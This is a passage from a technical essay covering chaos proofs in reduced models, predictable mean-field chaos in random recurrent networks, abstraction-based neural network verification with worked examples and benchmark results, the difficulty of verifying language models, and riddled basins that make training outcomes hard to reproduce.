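The theorem shows that chaotic solutions exist, but not that other solutions approach them. Simulations at this value of ν show a chaotic attractor, but no one has proved that it exists. The theorem doesn't rule out that a typical solution behaves irregularly for a while and then settles into a regular pattern. Tucker's result is stronger in this respect, although it concerns a smaller system.

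The restriction to odd solutions raises a similar issue. An odd solution stays odd, so the chaotic solutions also exist in the equation without this restriction. But a small disturbance that isn't odd might grow and carry the state away from the odd solutions, just as three-dimensional disturbances do in a two-dimensional flow.

### The condition, applied to a recurrent network

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky proofs suggest a general condition. A proof of chaos in a reduced model carries over if

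- the full system keeps the discarded part within known bounds for as long as the kept variables stay in the region that the proof uses, and
- the proof still works for every value of the discarded part within those bounds, including values that change over time.

A system with infinitely many variables also needs an argument about limits, as in the seventh step above, but a neural network doesn't because it is finite. Tucker's attractor survives small enough changes to Lorenz's three equations, but the effect of the discarded fluid modes is evidently too large, since including them removes the chaos.

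The first part of the condition is often easy to meet in a recurrent network, because tanh limits what each neuron can send. Take the earlier rank-one network, where κ is the average of the xᵢ and κ′ = −κ + 2 tanh κ, and add random connections with mean zero and variance g²/N. In a large network, the random matrix lengthens any list of firing rates by a factor of at most about 2g. Since no firing rate exceeds 1, the root-mean-square random input is at most 2g. The discarded part obeys z′ = −z plus some of this input, so if its root-mean-square size starts below 2g, it stays there. The equation for the average becomes

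κ′ = −κ + 2 tanh κ + E, with |E| ≤ 6g

The effect of z on the firing rates contributes up to 4g of the 6g, and the random input's own average contributes up to 2g. At κ = 0.88 the first two terms add up to 0.53, which is more than 6g if g is below 0.088. In that case κ always increases at 0.88, so a network that starts above 0.88 stays above it. The full network must then have a resting state above 0.88 and, by symmetry, another below −0.88.

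This is a worst-case bound, so the two states probably survive much stronger random connections. For a chaotic network of rank three, the proof would need the same kind of bound and covering relations whose margins exceed the error. When the random connections are strong, no bound of this kind is small enough, so researchers use a different reduction.

### Replacing N neurons with one random process

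Mean-field theory treats the input from the rest of the network as a random process with the right statistics. The standard example has only random connections:

xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ)

The weights Jᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, and φ converts a neuron's current into its firing rate. The reduction has four steps.

1. Each neuron's input is a sum of N small terms with random weights. As N grows, this input approaches a Gaussian random process η(t), and the inputs to different neurons become independent.
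2. A Gaussian process with mean zero is fully described by its covariance, the average of η(t)η(t+τ) for each delay τ. Here this equals g² times the average of φ(x(t))φ(x(t+τ)) over the neurons.
3. Every neuron then follows the same equation, x′ = −x + η(t), with its own random draw of η.
4. The neurons in the third step must produce the average used in the second. If Δ(τ) is the average of x(t)x(t+τ), this requires Δ″ = Δ − g²⟨φ(x(t))φ(x(t+τ))⟩, where the angle brackets denote an average that depends only on Δ(τ) and Δ(0).

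Solving the last equation gives Δ without simulating a network. Above a critical value of g the network is chaotic.

The reduction discards every individual connection and the state of every other neuron. Researchers have usually treated η as noise that keeps adding uncertainty, so that one neuron's past alone could not determine its future.

### A chaotic neuron whose past fixes its future

*Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon, 2026) shows that this view is wrong for some choices of φ. For these choices, someone who knew a neuron's entire past exactly could in principle predict its entire future without error, even though the network is chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

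The result depends on how smooth the trajectory is. Let P(ω) be the power of the neuron's activity at frequency ω. A classical theorem on Gaussian processes states that the exact past determines the future if and only if

∫ ln P(ω)/(1 + ω²) dω = −∞

If P falls off like e^(−cω), the integrand behaves like −c/ω at high frequencies and the integral diverges, so the past determines the future. The trajectory is then analytic, which means that its value and all its derivatives at one moment determine the whole curve. If P falls off like e^(−c√ω), the integrand behaves like −c/ω^1.5 and the integral is finite, so the past only partly determines the future.

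Yadav and colleagues attribute the fall-off of P to φ. Any function can be written as a combination of waves, and the smoother the function, the weaker its high-frequency waves. The condition on φ is that its high-frequency content falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian curve.

| Nonlinearity φ | Power at high frequencies | Does the exact past fix the future? |
|---|---|---|
| erf (the integral of a Gaussian curve, scaled to run from −1 to 1) | Exponential fall-off | Yes |
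| tanh | Slower than exponential | No |
| ReLU (zero for negative inputs, the input itself for positive ones) | Power law | No |
| tanh or ReLU smoothed with a Gaussian of any width | Exponential fall-off | Yes |

The functions tanh(x) and erf(0.886x) fall on opposite sides of this distinction, although they never differ by more than 0.04. Smoothing tanh by an arbitrarily small amount moves it to the same side as erf, but the time over which a realistic forecast works shrinks to zero as the amount of smoothing does.

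The negative result for tanh, that the mean-field model is unpredictable, also fails to carry over to finite networks, at least when "unpredictable" means that a neuron's exact past does not fix its future. Because tanh is analytic, every trajectory of a finite tanh network without noise is analytic in time, so a neuron's exact past fixes its future for every finite N. This stops being true only in the infinite limit that the mean-field model describes.

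### Forecasts from an imperfect past

Nobody can observe a neuron's past exactly, so Yadav and colleagues also worked out how far ahead an observer with limited information can forecast. They combine the neuron's value and its derivatives into a series of statistically independent quantities and assume that the observer knows only the first p. The forecast stays accurate for a time that grows as the logarithm of p, so forecasting twice as far ahead requires roughly p² quantities instead of p.

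They tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 neurons with φ = erf and g = 1.5. For each neuron, the forecast used 601 past values spanning three time constants, where the time constant is that with which a neuron's current would decay on its own. The procedure fitted 100 of the independent quantities to these values and used the first 20 to continue the trajectory. The average error across neurons was about the same as if the first 12 had been known perfectly. The network was more predictable than a noise-driven process whose correlations last equally long.

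The forecast doesn't use the connections or the activity of any other neuron, but it does use the covariance Δ, which is derived from φ and g. The samples came from a simulation without measurement noise, and noise in a real recording would make high derivatives very hard to estimate. White noise entering the network itself would make exact prediction impossible, because it gives the activity a power-law tail at high frequencies. According to Yadav and colleagues, the method can still separate the predictable part of the activity from the rest when such noise is weak.

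### Chaos and unpredictability

A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two copies of a system that start in slightly different states move apart or together. Unpredictability depends on what an observer knows, how precisely they know it, and what they want to forecast. The sign of the exponent doesn't determine whether a system is predictable. In the random network with φ = erf, the exponent is positive, but the exact past of one neuron fixes its future. In the equation x′ = −x + white noise, the exponent is −1 because two copies that receive the same noise approach each other, but even an exact record of the past doesn't determine what x does next.

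Even where both ideas apply, they involve different rates. Yadav and colleagues define α as the rate at which the information needed for a forecast moves into higher derivatives. Near the onset of chaos, for smooth odd functions φ that satisfy their condition, α is proportional to the distance of g from its critical value, while the Lyapunov exponent is proportional to the square of that distance.

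If an observer knows the equations and measures the current state with a small error, a positive exponent λ limits how far ahead they can forecast. The error grows by a factor of about e^(λt), so the forecast fails after roughly (1/λ) ln(tolerance/initial error). In Lorenz's model, an initial error of 10⁻⁶ reaches a tolerance of 1 after about 15 units of time, and one of 10⁻¹² after about 30. The same observer may still forecast long-run averages well. Separately, riddled basins, which a later section explains, can make it unpredictable which attractor a trajectory ends up in.

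A proof of chaos that carries over to a full network supports the claim that forecasts from an imprecisely known current state become unreliable after a time that depends on the precision. It doesn't rule out forecasting the network by other means.

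## Smaller networks that bound the original

The proof of chaos for the flame-front equation carried over because Wilczak and Zgliczyński bounded every amplitude they left out. Researchers who verify neural networks try to prove that a network never misbehaves on any permitted input. They can build the bound into the reduced model itself by constructing a smaller network, called an over-approximation, whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network never exceeds some limit, the original never exceeds it either.

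Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, developed the method for ReLU networks. They write each claim in the form "for every permitted input x, the output N(x) is at most c". Adding a few neurons puts claims about several outputs in this form. To claim that output y₂ never exceeds y₁ or y₃, for example, one adds the new output ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and claims it is never above zero.

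### Merging neurons of one type

Before merging neurons, the builder sorts them by their effect on the output. Raising the value of an increasing neuron can never lower the output, and raising the value of a decreasing neuron can never raise it. The sorting works backwards from the output. A neuron is increasing if its positive weights all lead to increasing neurons and its negative weights all lead to decreasing ones. It is decreasing if the signs are reversed.

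Many neurons have outgoing weights of both types. The builder replaces each of these neurons with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and so the same value, and divides the outgoing weights between them by type. The network's output does not change. Elboher and colleagues also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, which can quadruple the number of hidden neurons. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) showed in *Abstraction and Refinement* that two copies are enough.

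The builder can then merge any two increasing neurons in the same layer:

1. From each neuron in the previous layer, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights. It also takes the larger of the two biases.
2. To each neuron in the next layer, it sends the sum of the two outgoing weights.

For two decreasing neurons, the builder takes the smaller incoming weights and biases instead, and again adds the outgoing weights.

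If its inputs are not negative, a merged increasing neuron has a value at least as large as either of the neurons it replaces. Its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs, so it has at least their combined effect, and the network's output can only rise or stay the same. Values from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, but the network's own inputs may be, and the builder then has to shift them first.

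Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

N = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

This is the distance between a and b, so its largest value is 1. Both hidden neurons are increasing, because both have an outgoing weight of 1. Their incoming weights from a are 1 and −1, and the larger is 1. Their weights from b are −1 and 1, and again the larger is 1. The outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

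N̄ = 2·ReLU(a + b)

If a could be negative, the bound would fail. At a = −1 and b = 0, N is 1 but N̄ is 0.

### Guarantees carry over, failures need a replay

The largest value of N̄ is 4, at a = b = 1, which proves that N never exceeds 4. This bound holds for every permitted input, whereas the statistical tests of faithfulness described earlier measure only an average.

The claim that the output never exceeds 1.5 is also true of N, but checking N̄ cannot prove it because N̄ outputs 4 at (1, 1). This counterexample is spurious, since N outputs 0 at the same point.

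An under-approximation, by contrast, never outputs more than the original, so when it exceeds an upper limit, the original does too, but its guarantees of staying below a limit do not carry over. Deleting the second neuron gives ReLU(a − b), which never exceeds N. It equals 1 at (1, 0), which proves without running N that N exceeds 0.5 there. When b is at least a, however, the reduced network always gives 0, while N reaches 1 at (0, 1).

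| Reduced network | It never exceeds c | It exceeds c at some input |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | Neither does the original | Run the original on that input |
| Under-approximation | Nothing follows | The original exceeds c there too |
| Neither | Nothing follows | Run the original on that input |

The projected bracket networks of Friedman and colleagues belong in the last row, because their outputs could be higher or lower than the original's. The direction of the bound also has to suit the claim. N̄ bounds N only from above, so it can't be used to show that N always stays above some minimum. To show that, the builder would reverse the sign of the output and merge again.

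### The refinement loop

A spurious counterexample shows that the reduced network is too coarse, and it can also help to show where. Elboher and colleagues use it in a loop, a technique that engineers already used to verify hardware and software under the name of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Sort and merge the neurons of N to obtain N̄.
2. Ask a verifier whether N̄(x) exceeds c for any permitted x.
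3. If it never does, stop. The claim is true of N.
4. Otherwise, run N on the counterexample x. If N(x) exceeds c, stop. The claim is false.
5. If N(x) does not exceed c, split one of the merged neurons and return to step 2.

After each split, the new network's output lies between those of N and the previous N̄ at every input. The loop must end, because in the worst case it undoes every merge and the verifier checks N itself. This happens in the example because N̄ has only one merged neuron. Splitting it restores N, so merging added a step without saving any work.

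The choice of which neuron to split off affects the speed but not the correctness of the answer. Elboher and colleagues run the counterexample through both networks and compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. They multiply the difference in value by the difference in incoming weight, and separate the neuron with the largest product. In their example, a merged neuron has the value 4 where the three originals have 1, 4 and 2. The largest products for the three neurons are 9, 0 and 4, so they separate the first.

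The loop normally starts each check from scratch. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, found a way to reuse some results from earlier checks. If the verifier has shown that no violation occurs while a merged increasing neuron is active (its input is positive), then after the split the verifier can skip every case in which both restored neurons are active. The drawback is that the loop, which could otherwise use any verifier, now needs one modified to store and use this information.

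### Gains measured from 2019 to 2022

The early tests are dated, but they show when merging helps. Most used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each has 300 hidden neurons, or 310 with its inputs and outputs. Others used networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Many of the claims were about robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each input changes by no more than δ. The table compares the loop with Marabou, the verifier it called in step 2.

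| Test | Queries finished, with and without merging | Time in seconds, with and without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, 90 ACAS Xu queries | 58 and 35 | 1,045 and 63,671 (median) |
| Elboher and colleagues, 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries | 805 and 893 | 0.026 and 15.07 (median) |
| Liu and colleagues, 25 digit queries, δ = 0.02 | 25 and 25 | 100 and 60 (average) |
| Liu and colleagues, 25 digit queries, δ = 0.03 | 25 and 22 | 972 and 7,085 (average) |
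| Liu and colleagues, 12 photograph queries, δ = 0.002 | 8 and 4 | 12,545 and 28,516 (average) |

The medians cover only the queries that both methods finished, so they leave out timeouts. In the second row, merging was far faster on most robustness queries, but it timed out at 20 hours on 88 more of them than Marabou alone did. It also took longer than Marabou alone on the easiest digit queries.

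The final networks were sometimes larger than the originals. In the first test, they averaged 385 neurons, compared with the original 310, because the sorting had first created up to four copies of each hidden neuron. In the robustness test, they averaged 104. When Liu and colleagues ran the 2019 framework on ACAS Xu with a one-hour limit, its final networks averaged 684 to 887 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the originals. Their own method ended with 210 to 271 and was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster.

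Besides making fewer copies, Liu and colleagues can freeze a neuron by replacing it with a constant. For an increasing neuron, the constant is an upper bound on its value. In the example, ReLU(b − a) never exceeds 1, so freezing it gives ReLU(a − b) + 1. The largest value of this network is 2, which is a tighter bound than the 4 from merging but still too loose to prove a bound of 1.5.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to reduce spurious counterexamples by changing the limit c as well. If the merged network's output is always at least d above the original's, the verifier can use c + d as the limit for the merged network. Their example is N(x) = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), with x between 20 and 21 and a limit of 800. N lies between 680 and 714, but the merged network 7·ReLU(10x) lies between 1,400 and 1,470, which exceeds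 the limit. The gap is at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the limit can be raised to 800 + 686 = 1,486, and the merged network stays below that.

The calculation needs an upper bound on the original's output, here 714, which already proves the claim because it is below 800. Whenever a raised limit leads to a proof, this upper bound is enough by itself. Let U be the upper bound on the original and L the lower bound on the merged network, so that d = L − U. If the merged network never exceeds c + L − U, then L cannot exceed that limit either, so U is at most c. Raising the limit therefore proves no claim that comparing U with c would not also prove. It can still help with false claims by ruling out some spurious counterexamples before the loop finds a real one.

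Cohen and colleagues report that their method finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the 2019 framework. Their comparison of ways to calculate the bounds suggests that much of this gain came from tighter bounds. The method finished 851 ACAS Xu queries with tighter bounds, but with the loosest bounds it finished 397, the same number as the 2019 framework.

### Bounding the original directly

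The leading verifiers rely on such bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on equal-cost hardware. The winner, α,β-CROWN, keeps the original network and bounds the values its neurons can take, layer by layer. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

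In the example, a − b and b − a both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the output between 0 and 2. This bound of 2 is tighter than the merged network's bound of 4. Splitting the inputs into two cases then proves the claim that the output never exceeds 1.5. If a is at least b, the output is a − b, and otherwise it is b − a. In either case, the output is at most 1.

Merging has also changed. CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that came sixth in the competition, can merge neurons with similar bounds by removing them and adding the range of their combined effect to the next layer, much as the proofs for the flame-front equation replaced neglected modes with intervals. Removing the second neuron of the example leaves ReLU(a − b) plus an unknown number between 0 and 1, which bounds the original from both sides. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses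 networks merged and refined in this way to prove that a set of input features explains the network's answer, meaning that those features fix the answer however much the others vary within a given range.

The largest network that Liu and colleagues tested had 3,682 neurons, of which 3,072 were inputs and only 600 were hidden. Tools that bound the original network directly are tested on much larger networks. The 2026 benchmarks included a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

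### Checking the verifier

A guarantee is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Verifiers are complicated, they usually calculate with rounded numbers, and even the best sometimes give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

A claimed failure is easy to check by running the original network, but rounding can matter when the output is very close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limit only within a small tolerance, so the judges could count both one tool's proof of a claim and another tool's counterexample to it as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly when the organisers run it on a fixed reference version of the network.

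A guarantee needs a written proof that a separate program can check. To prove that N̄ = 2·ReLU(a + b) never exceeds 4, suppose that its output y exceeds 4. If the neuron is inactive, y = 0. If it is active, y = 2a + 2b, which is at most 4 because a and b are at most 1. Both cases contradict the assumption. A network with k neurons that can be active or inactive may need up to 2ᵏ such cases, so a smaller network can have a much shorter proof.

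Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present PICID, a verifier for ReLU networks that writes its proofs in a standard format. Carcara, a separate and simpler program that avoids rounding errors, checks the proofs. More than 99 per cent of them passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused it. The proofs do not cover the earlier step of translating the network into equations, so Carcara would miss a mistake made there.

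Merging adds another stage that needs a proof. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One part shows that the merged network satisfies the claim. The other shows that the merged network bounds the original, so the claim holds for the original too. They worked out the rules for CORA's version of merging but left implementation and testing for later.

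### Why language models are harder

Language models have billions of weights, and verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Their design also interferes with sorting neurons into increasing and decreasing ones. Many use activation functions such as GELU, which falls slightly before it rises, so a larger input can give a smaller output. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the text. If a layer computes w·v, raising w raises the result when v is positive and lowers it when v is negative. A neuron that affects w is then neither increasing nor decreasing, so the merging rule does not apply.

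Direct bounds can handle attention, and α,β-CROWN's software supports transformers, but the bounds easily become loose. Suppose attention averages two values, both equal to 10, with weights that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights sum to one, so the average is always 10, but a calculation that treats the weights as independent gives a range from 8 to 12. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves this part of the problem exactly to tighten the bounds. Looseness also builds up with depth. If every layer made the range twice as wide as necessary, the range after 30 layers would be about a billion times too wide.

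Even with perfect bounds, someone would have to state the claim formally. Robustness is easy to state for an image, where each pixel may change by at most δ. A slightly altered token vector usually corresponds to no token, so a guarantee that covers small changes to the vectors covers few changes of wording. A claim that one token never scores higher than another is a simple inequality, but a claim about a whole answer involves running the network once for every token. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for writing claims, allows several networks in one claim, but it has no formula for "harmful advice". A developer could train a second network to recognise such advice and prove that it never flags the first network's answers. This would not prove that the answers are harmless, because the second network may misclassify them.

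Some researchers seek a weaker guarantee or use a different reduced model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks to bound a probability instead of ruling out every failure. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses automata, simple abstract machines whose abilities mathematicians understand well. A safety proof for an automaton applies to the transformer only if someone also proves that the automaton's possible behaviors include all of the transformer's.

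## Unpredictable training outcomes: from four weights to deep networks

The same network, trained twice from almost identical starting weights, can end with different weights and give different answers. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trace this to the shape of the basins of attraction. They work out the explanation in a network with four weights, then look for signs of it in much larger networks. Unlike the merged network a verifier uses, the four-weight network does not bound the larger ones, so extending the explanation to them requires other evidence.

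Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, replaces the list of weights w with w − η∇L at each step. The loss L measures the network's errors on the training data, ∇L is the gradient of L, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

### Basins full of holes

In the earlier two-variable example, the line y = 0 separates the basins. A start at y = 0.01 leads to +0.316, and so does every start less than 0.01 away from it. Almost every start in an ordinary basin is similarly surrounded by starts that lead to the same outcome. In a riddled basin, every ball around every point, however small, contains a positive volume of starts that lead somewhere else. The basin also has a positive volume, so some random starts land in it.

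A simple system shows how this can happen. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, x doubles and drops its whole part, so its digits move one place to the left. A second number, d, doubles if the dropped digit is 1 and is divided by 3 if it is 0. Once d exceeds 1, the state moves to another attractor and never returns.

On the line d = 0 the motion is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or 0.69. The transverse Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small distance from the line grows, is (ln 2 − ln 3)/2 = −0.20. Because it is negative, most starting points near the line approach it. But ten 1s in a row in the digits of x multiply d by 1,024, which is enough to carry a point starting at d = 0.001 away for good. About 2 or 3 per cent of starting points at that distance escape. Escaping points also lie arbitrarily close to any given starting point, because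 one can keep the first hundred or thousand digits of x and follow them with a long enough run of 1s.

*Intermingled basins in coupled Lorenz systems* (2011) lists the standard conditions for a riddled basin, and Ly and Gong use a similar list:

1. The system has an invariant subspace that contains a chaotic attractor.
2. The transverse exponent is negative, so the subspace attracts on average.
3. Some periodic orbits inside the attractor nevertheless repel in the transverse direction.
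4. Another attractor exists outside the subspace, and repelled trajectories can reach it.

In the digit system, the orbit that repeats the digits 0, 1, 1 multiplies d by 4/3 every three steps, so it repels. Chaotic trajectories that start all over the basin pass close to such orbits, which spreads the holes throughout it. Researchers have found the same structure in several small systems. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) includes two coupled copies of the logistic map, a standard chaotic rule, with a small negative transverse exponent.

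### The uncertainty exponent

The uncertainty exponent φ measures how hard an outcome is to predict. Let f(ε) be the fraction of random pairs of starting points within a distance ε of each other that end in different attractors. For small ε, this fraction usually follows a power law, f(ε) ∝ ε^φ. Halving f then requires specifying the starting point 2^(1/φ) times more precisely.

A smooth border has φ = 1, so doubling the precision halves the uncertainty. Fractal borders, which have structure at every scale, have a lower φ. *Frustration induced transient chaos, fractal and riddled basins* (2019) reports 0.24 for a set of coupled oscillators. Ly and Gong measured 0.080 in their four-weight network.

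| System | φ | Extra precision that halves the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth border | 1 | 2 times |
| Coupled oscillators, fractal border | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Four-weight network | 0.080 | 5,800 times |
| Digit system | 0.037 | Over 100 million times |

The digit system's exponent is so low because, eventually, each further digit of x that an observer learns reduces the uncertain fraction by only about 2.5 per cent.

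A formula links φ to the Lyapunov exponents. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) tests it on a model of two competing beetle species, where each attractor is the extinction of one species:

φ = λ⊥²/(4Dλ∥)

Here λ⊥ is the transverse exponent, λ∥ is the exponent within the subspace, and D is half the variance of the transverse growth rate per step. The formula assumes that the distance from the subspace changes like a random walk. It gives 0.037 for the digit system. In the beetle model, it agreed well with measured exponents of about 0.01 or less.

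### Four weights and eight data points

Ly and Gong's minimal model has two tanh neurons, each with one incoming weight b and one outgoing weight a:

N(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

They trained it on eight data points by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 2.7.

The model has two invariant planes because of its symmetry. Let r(x) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x. The gradient for aᵢ is the average of r tanh(bᵢx) over the data, and the gradient for bᵢ is the average of r aᵢx(1 − tanh²(bᵢx)). Two neurons with equal weights therefore receive equal updates and stay equal. If their weights are exactly opposite, the updates are also opposite, because tanh(−bx) = −tanh(bx), and the weights stay opposite. This holds for any data and any learning rate.

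It does not establish that the motion in the planes is chaotic or that the planes attract, so Ly and Gong relied on simulation for both. They computed a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1192 within the plane of equal neurons, so a small gap there grows tenfold about every 19 steps. The larger of the two transverse exponents was −0.0190, so a small distance from the plane halves about every 36 steps on average. To estimate the uncertainty exponent, they trained 10,000 pairs of networks at each value of ε, starting one unit from both planes and stopping after 1,000 steps.

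The measured 0.080 agrees reasonably, though not closely, with the theory. Near the subspace, the share of starting points that escape shrinks as a power of their distance from it, and by the same random-walk argument that power is |λ⊥|/D. With Ly and Gong's two exponents, the formula gives φ as 0.040 times this power. In the beetle model the power was about 1, which symmetry between the two attractors would explain. The planes of the four-weight model are also mirror images of each other, but some of its runs diverge to infinity, so 1 is only a rough guess there. It would make φ about 0.04, half the measured figure. Halving the uncertainty would then take 33 million times more precision, compared with 5,800 times more at the measured 0.080.

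A more serious gap is that the chaotic attractor may not exist. The run that Ly and Gong used to compute the exponents started inside the plane, moved chaotically for about 94,000 steps and then diverged. They discarded the end of the run and treated the rest as a long transient that approximates the attractor. If the divergence is genuine and typical, the plane contains no chaotic attractor in the strict sense, and the basin is riddled only while the transient lasts. Proving that the attractor exists, as Tucker did for the Lorenz equations, would require finding a region that trajectories provably never leave.

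Individual runs should also be treated with some caution. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* warns that when an attractor contains orbits with different numbers of unstable directions, as a riddled one does, rounding errors can produce computed trajectories that no true trajectory follows for long. A computed map of the basins can then be statistically accurate even though many of its individual points are wrong.

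Riddling also depends on the learning rate. Ly and Gong found no riddling in this model at a learning rate of 0.1, and a mixture of riddled and ordinary pieces at 1. At 3 the chaotic motion is only transient, and its temporary basin is riddled with starting points from which training diverges. The case for true riddling therefore applies to a range of learning rates around 2.7.

### Tens of thousands of training runs

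According to Ly and Gong, a rigorous test for riddling requires training tens of thousands of networks, which is not feasible with the most advanced ones. Their main deep network is VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier that they narrowed to 12,036 weights so that they could train it many times. It uses tanh and has no offsets. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and each run lasted 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. They deliberately mislabelled half the training images, which makes the task harder and shortens the experiments by speeding up the collapse of neurons.

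A neuron has collapsed when its incoming and outgoing weights have all gone to zero. It receives no further updates, so the states in which a given set of neurons has collapsed form an invariant subspace. Ly and Gong identified each run's destination by listing the neurons whose weights had a total length below 0.01 at the end of training.

They mapped the destinations of a 255 by 255 grid of starts in a plane through weight space, training from one quarter of the starts and filling in the rest by symmetry. The map contains 1,772 destinations, and magnifying part of it reveals further mixing. They measured the uncertainty exponent around one start and found 0.000 ± 0.002. The result was the same on graphics processors, which introduce small random differences, and on ordinary processors, which repeat a calculation exactly. When they changed only the last binary digit of one weight, 47.7 per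 cent of pairs still had different destinations.

With correct labels, the exponent was −0.003 ± 0.007, so the mislabelled images are not essential. Ly and Gong also measured churn, the share of inputs on which two trained networks disagree. The table includes BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. The two networks in each pair started from nearly identical weights.

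| Network | Learning rate | Average churn |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-12, half the labels wrong | 0.1 | 2.9% |
| VGG-12, correct labels | 0.1 | 3.5% |
| VGG-12, correct labels | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| BERT | 0.00005 | 27% |
| BERT | 0.0000001 | 0.1% |

At the higher learning rates, churn hardly depended on the distance between the starting points. For BERT, churn stayed level as that distance shrank by ten orders of magnitude. In the VGG-12 runs with correct labels, it stayed nearly level over six orders of magnitude, then fell suddenly to zero at the smallest distances. Ly and Gong attributed the drop to floating-point errors.

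Training becomes reproducible again at small learning rates, but performance usually gets worse. Ly and Gong found this trade-off in most of their configurations, though not in VGG-12 with correct labels. The return of reproducibility is consistent with riddling, but also with any other explanation that depends on chaos. As the steps become very small, gradient descent follows the loss downhill, and a path that always goes downhill cannot keep circulating chaotically.

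### From the small model to the large one

The symmetries carry over to the deep networks because the argument about tanh applies to any layer of tanh neurons in a network of any size. The deep networks therefore have invariant subspaces of the same kinds. The other conditions for riddling depend on how the weights move during training, so symmetry does not determine whether they hold.

| Condition | Four-weight model | VGG-12 |
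|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspaces | Proved | Proved |
| Attraction on average | Computed, exponent −0.0190 | Seen in runs of 30 epochs |
| Chaotic attractor inside a subspace | Simulated for about 94,000 steps | Not shown |
| Repelling periodic orbits inside the attractor | Depend on the attractor above | Not shown |
| Competing destinations | The other plane and infinity | 1,772 in one map |

The theory also assumes that the same rule applies at every step. VGG-12 trains on a different batch of 128 images at each step, so its rule keeps changing, although Ly and Gong also ran a version with plain gradient descent.

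Adding a third tanh neuron to the four-weight model, with the same eight data points, shows what a real proof would require. If the new neuron's weights a₃ and b₃ start at zero, they stay there, so the larger network contains the four-weight model exactly. But almost no random start has a₃ = b₃ = 0, so it matters whether small values shrink. Let c be the average of r(x)x over the data at a given step. For small weights, one training step multiplies a₃ + b₃ by 1 − ηc and a₃ − b₃ by 1 + ηc. If c is a nonzero constant and ηc is small, one of the two combinations grows. Both can shrink only if c varies so that the long-run averages of ln|1 − ηc| and ln|1 + ηc| are both negative.

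A researcher can compute these averages from a run of the four-weight model. If both are negative, the subspace attracts on average, and the chaotic motion inside it can be relevant to the wider network. If either is positive, the third neuron typically becomes active and the small model no longer describes the training. A similar calculation for VGG-12 would have to cover thousands of weights and use that network's own data.

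Ly and Gong describe their evidence from deep networks as signatures "consistent with riddling" and call riddled basins a candidate explanation. This wording is accurate. They do not claim to have proved riddling in these networks, so people who cite the work as proof that training outcomes are unpredictable overstate its findings.

### What an exponent of zero can mean

Researchers often treat a value of the exponent φ near zero as a sign of riddling, as *Frustration induced transient chaos, fractal and riddled basins* does, but an ordinary fractal border can also give a value near zero. For an ordinary fractal border, φ is the number of variables minus the border's dimension. A border of dimension 3.92 in the space of four weights would give 0.080, the value that Ly and Gong measured. In the space of 12,036 weights, a border of dimension 12,035.999 would give 0.001, well within their margin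 of error.

For riddled basins, as for ordinary fractal borders, f(ε) tends to zero as ε does. This follows from a standard theorem of Lebesgue, by which almost every point of a basin with positive volume has neighbours that lie increasingly in the same basin as the neighbourhood shrinks. Ly and Gong therefore draw too strong a contrast when they write that riddling departs drastically from the fall to zero seen with an ordinary fractal border. In riddled basins f falls very slowly, as in the four-weight model, where the exponent is 0.080. Riddling differs in that no start has a completely safe neighbourhood, which no finite number of runs can establish.

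By the same theorem, if the computer calculated exactly, the flat curve measured in VGG-12 would have to bend at some scale below those the experiment can reach. A long but temporary stretch of chaos would produce such a curve without any riddling. One example is a rule that doubles x and drops the whole part, applied 60 times, with the next binary digit as the outcome. Two starts much more than 10⁻¹⁸ apart disagree half the time, so a test in double precision, which has a resolution of about 10⁻¹⁶, finds an exponent of zero. Yet the outcomes alternate between tiny intervals, and every start inside an interval has a neighbourhood where the outcome stays the same. A VGG-12 run takes about 14,000 steps, long enough for a chaotic stretch to amplify the smallest difference the computer can store.

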